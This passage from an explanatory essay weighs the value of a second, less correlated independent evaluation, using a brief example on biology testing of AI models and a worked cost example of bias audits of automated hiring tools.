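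Paying for a different method would also be worthwhile. At a 0.5% chance of a flaw, cutting the correlation from 0.5 to zero is worth about $39 million per model. One team could question the model directly while the other tested whether it helped untrained people complete a harmless laboratory task. The stronger objection is the shortage of specialists. If a rival's equally capable model has had no outside biology test, the second team should test that model first.

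A bias audit of a hiring tool is a very different case. New York City, for example, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent audit every year, which compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. Suppose 20% of tools have a serious bias, and that such a bias would cost rejected applicants and the employer $2 million. The second audit costs $30,000, a wrongful delay costs $100,000, and the auditors' error rates are the same as before.

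If the second auditor recalculates the same ratios from the same records, the correlation might be 0.9, and the gain would be $6,400, far less than the audit's price. The second auditor could instead submit matched pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent sex or race. The correlation might then be 0.3. The gain would be about $45,000 and the total cost about $33,000, so this audit would be worth buying.

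The employer could also check its selection rates every month and correct the tool. If that cut the loss to $500,000, even the matched applications would no longer be worth their price. But if the vendor sells the same tool to 100 employers, one more audit could protect applicants to all of them. Without the monthly checks, even the auditor with a correlation of 0.9 would then bring a gain of $640,000 for about $68,000.
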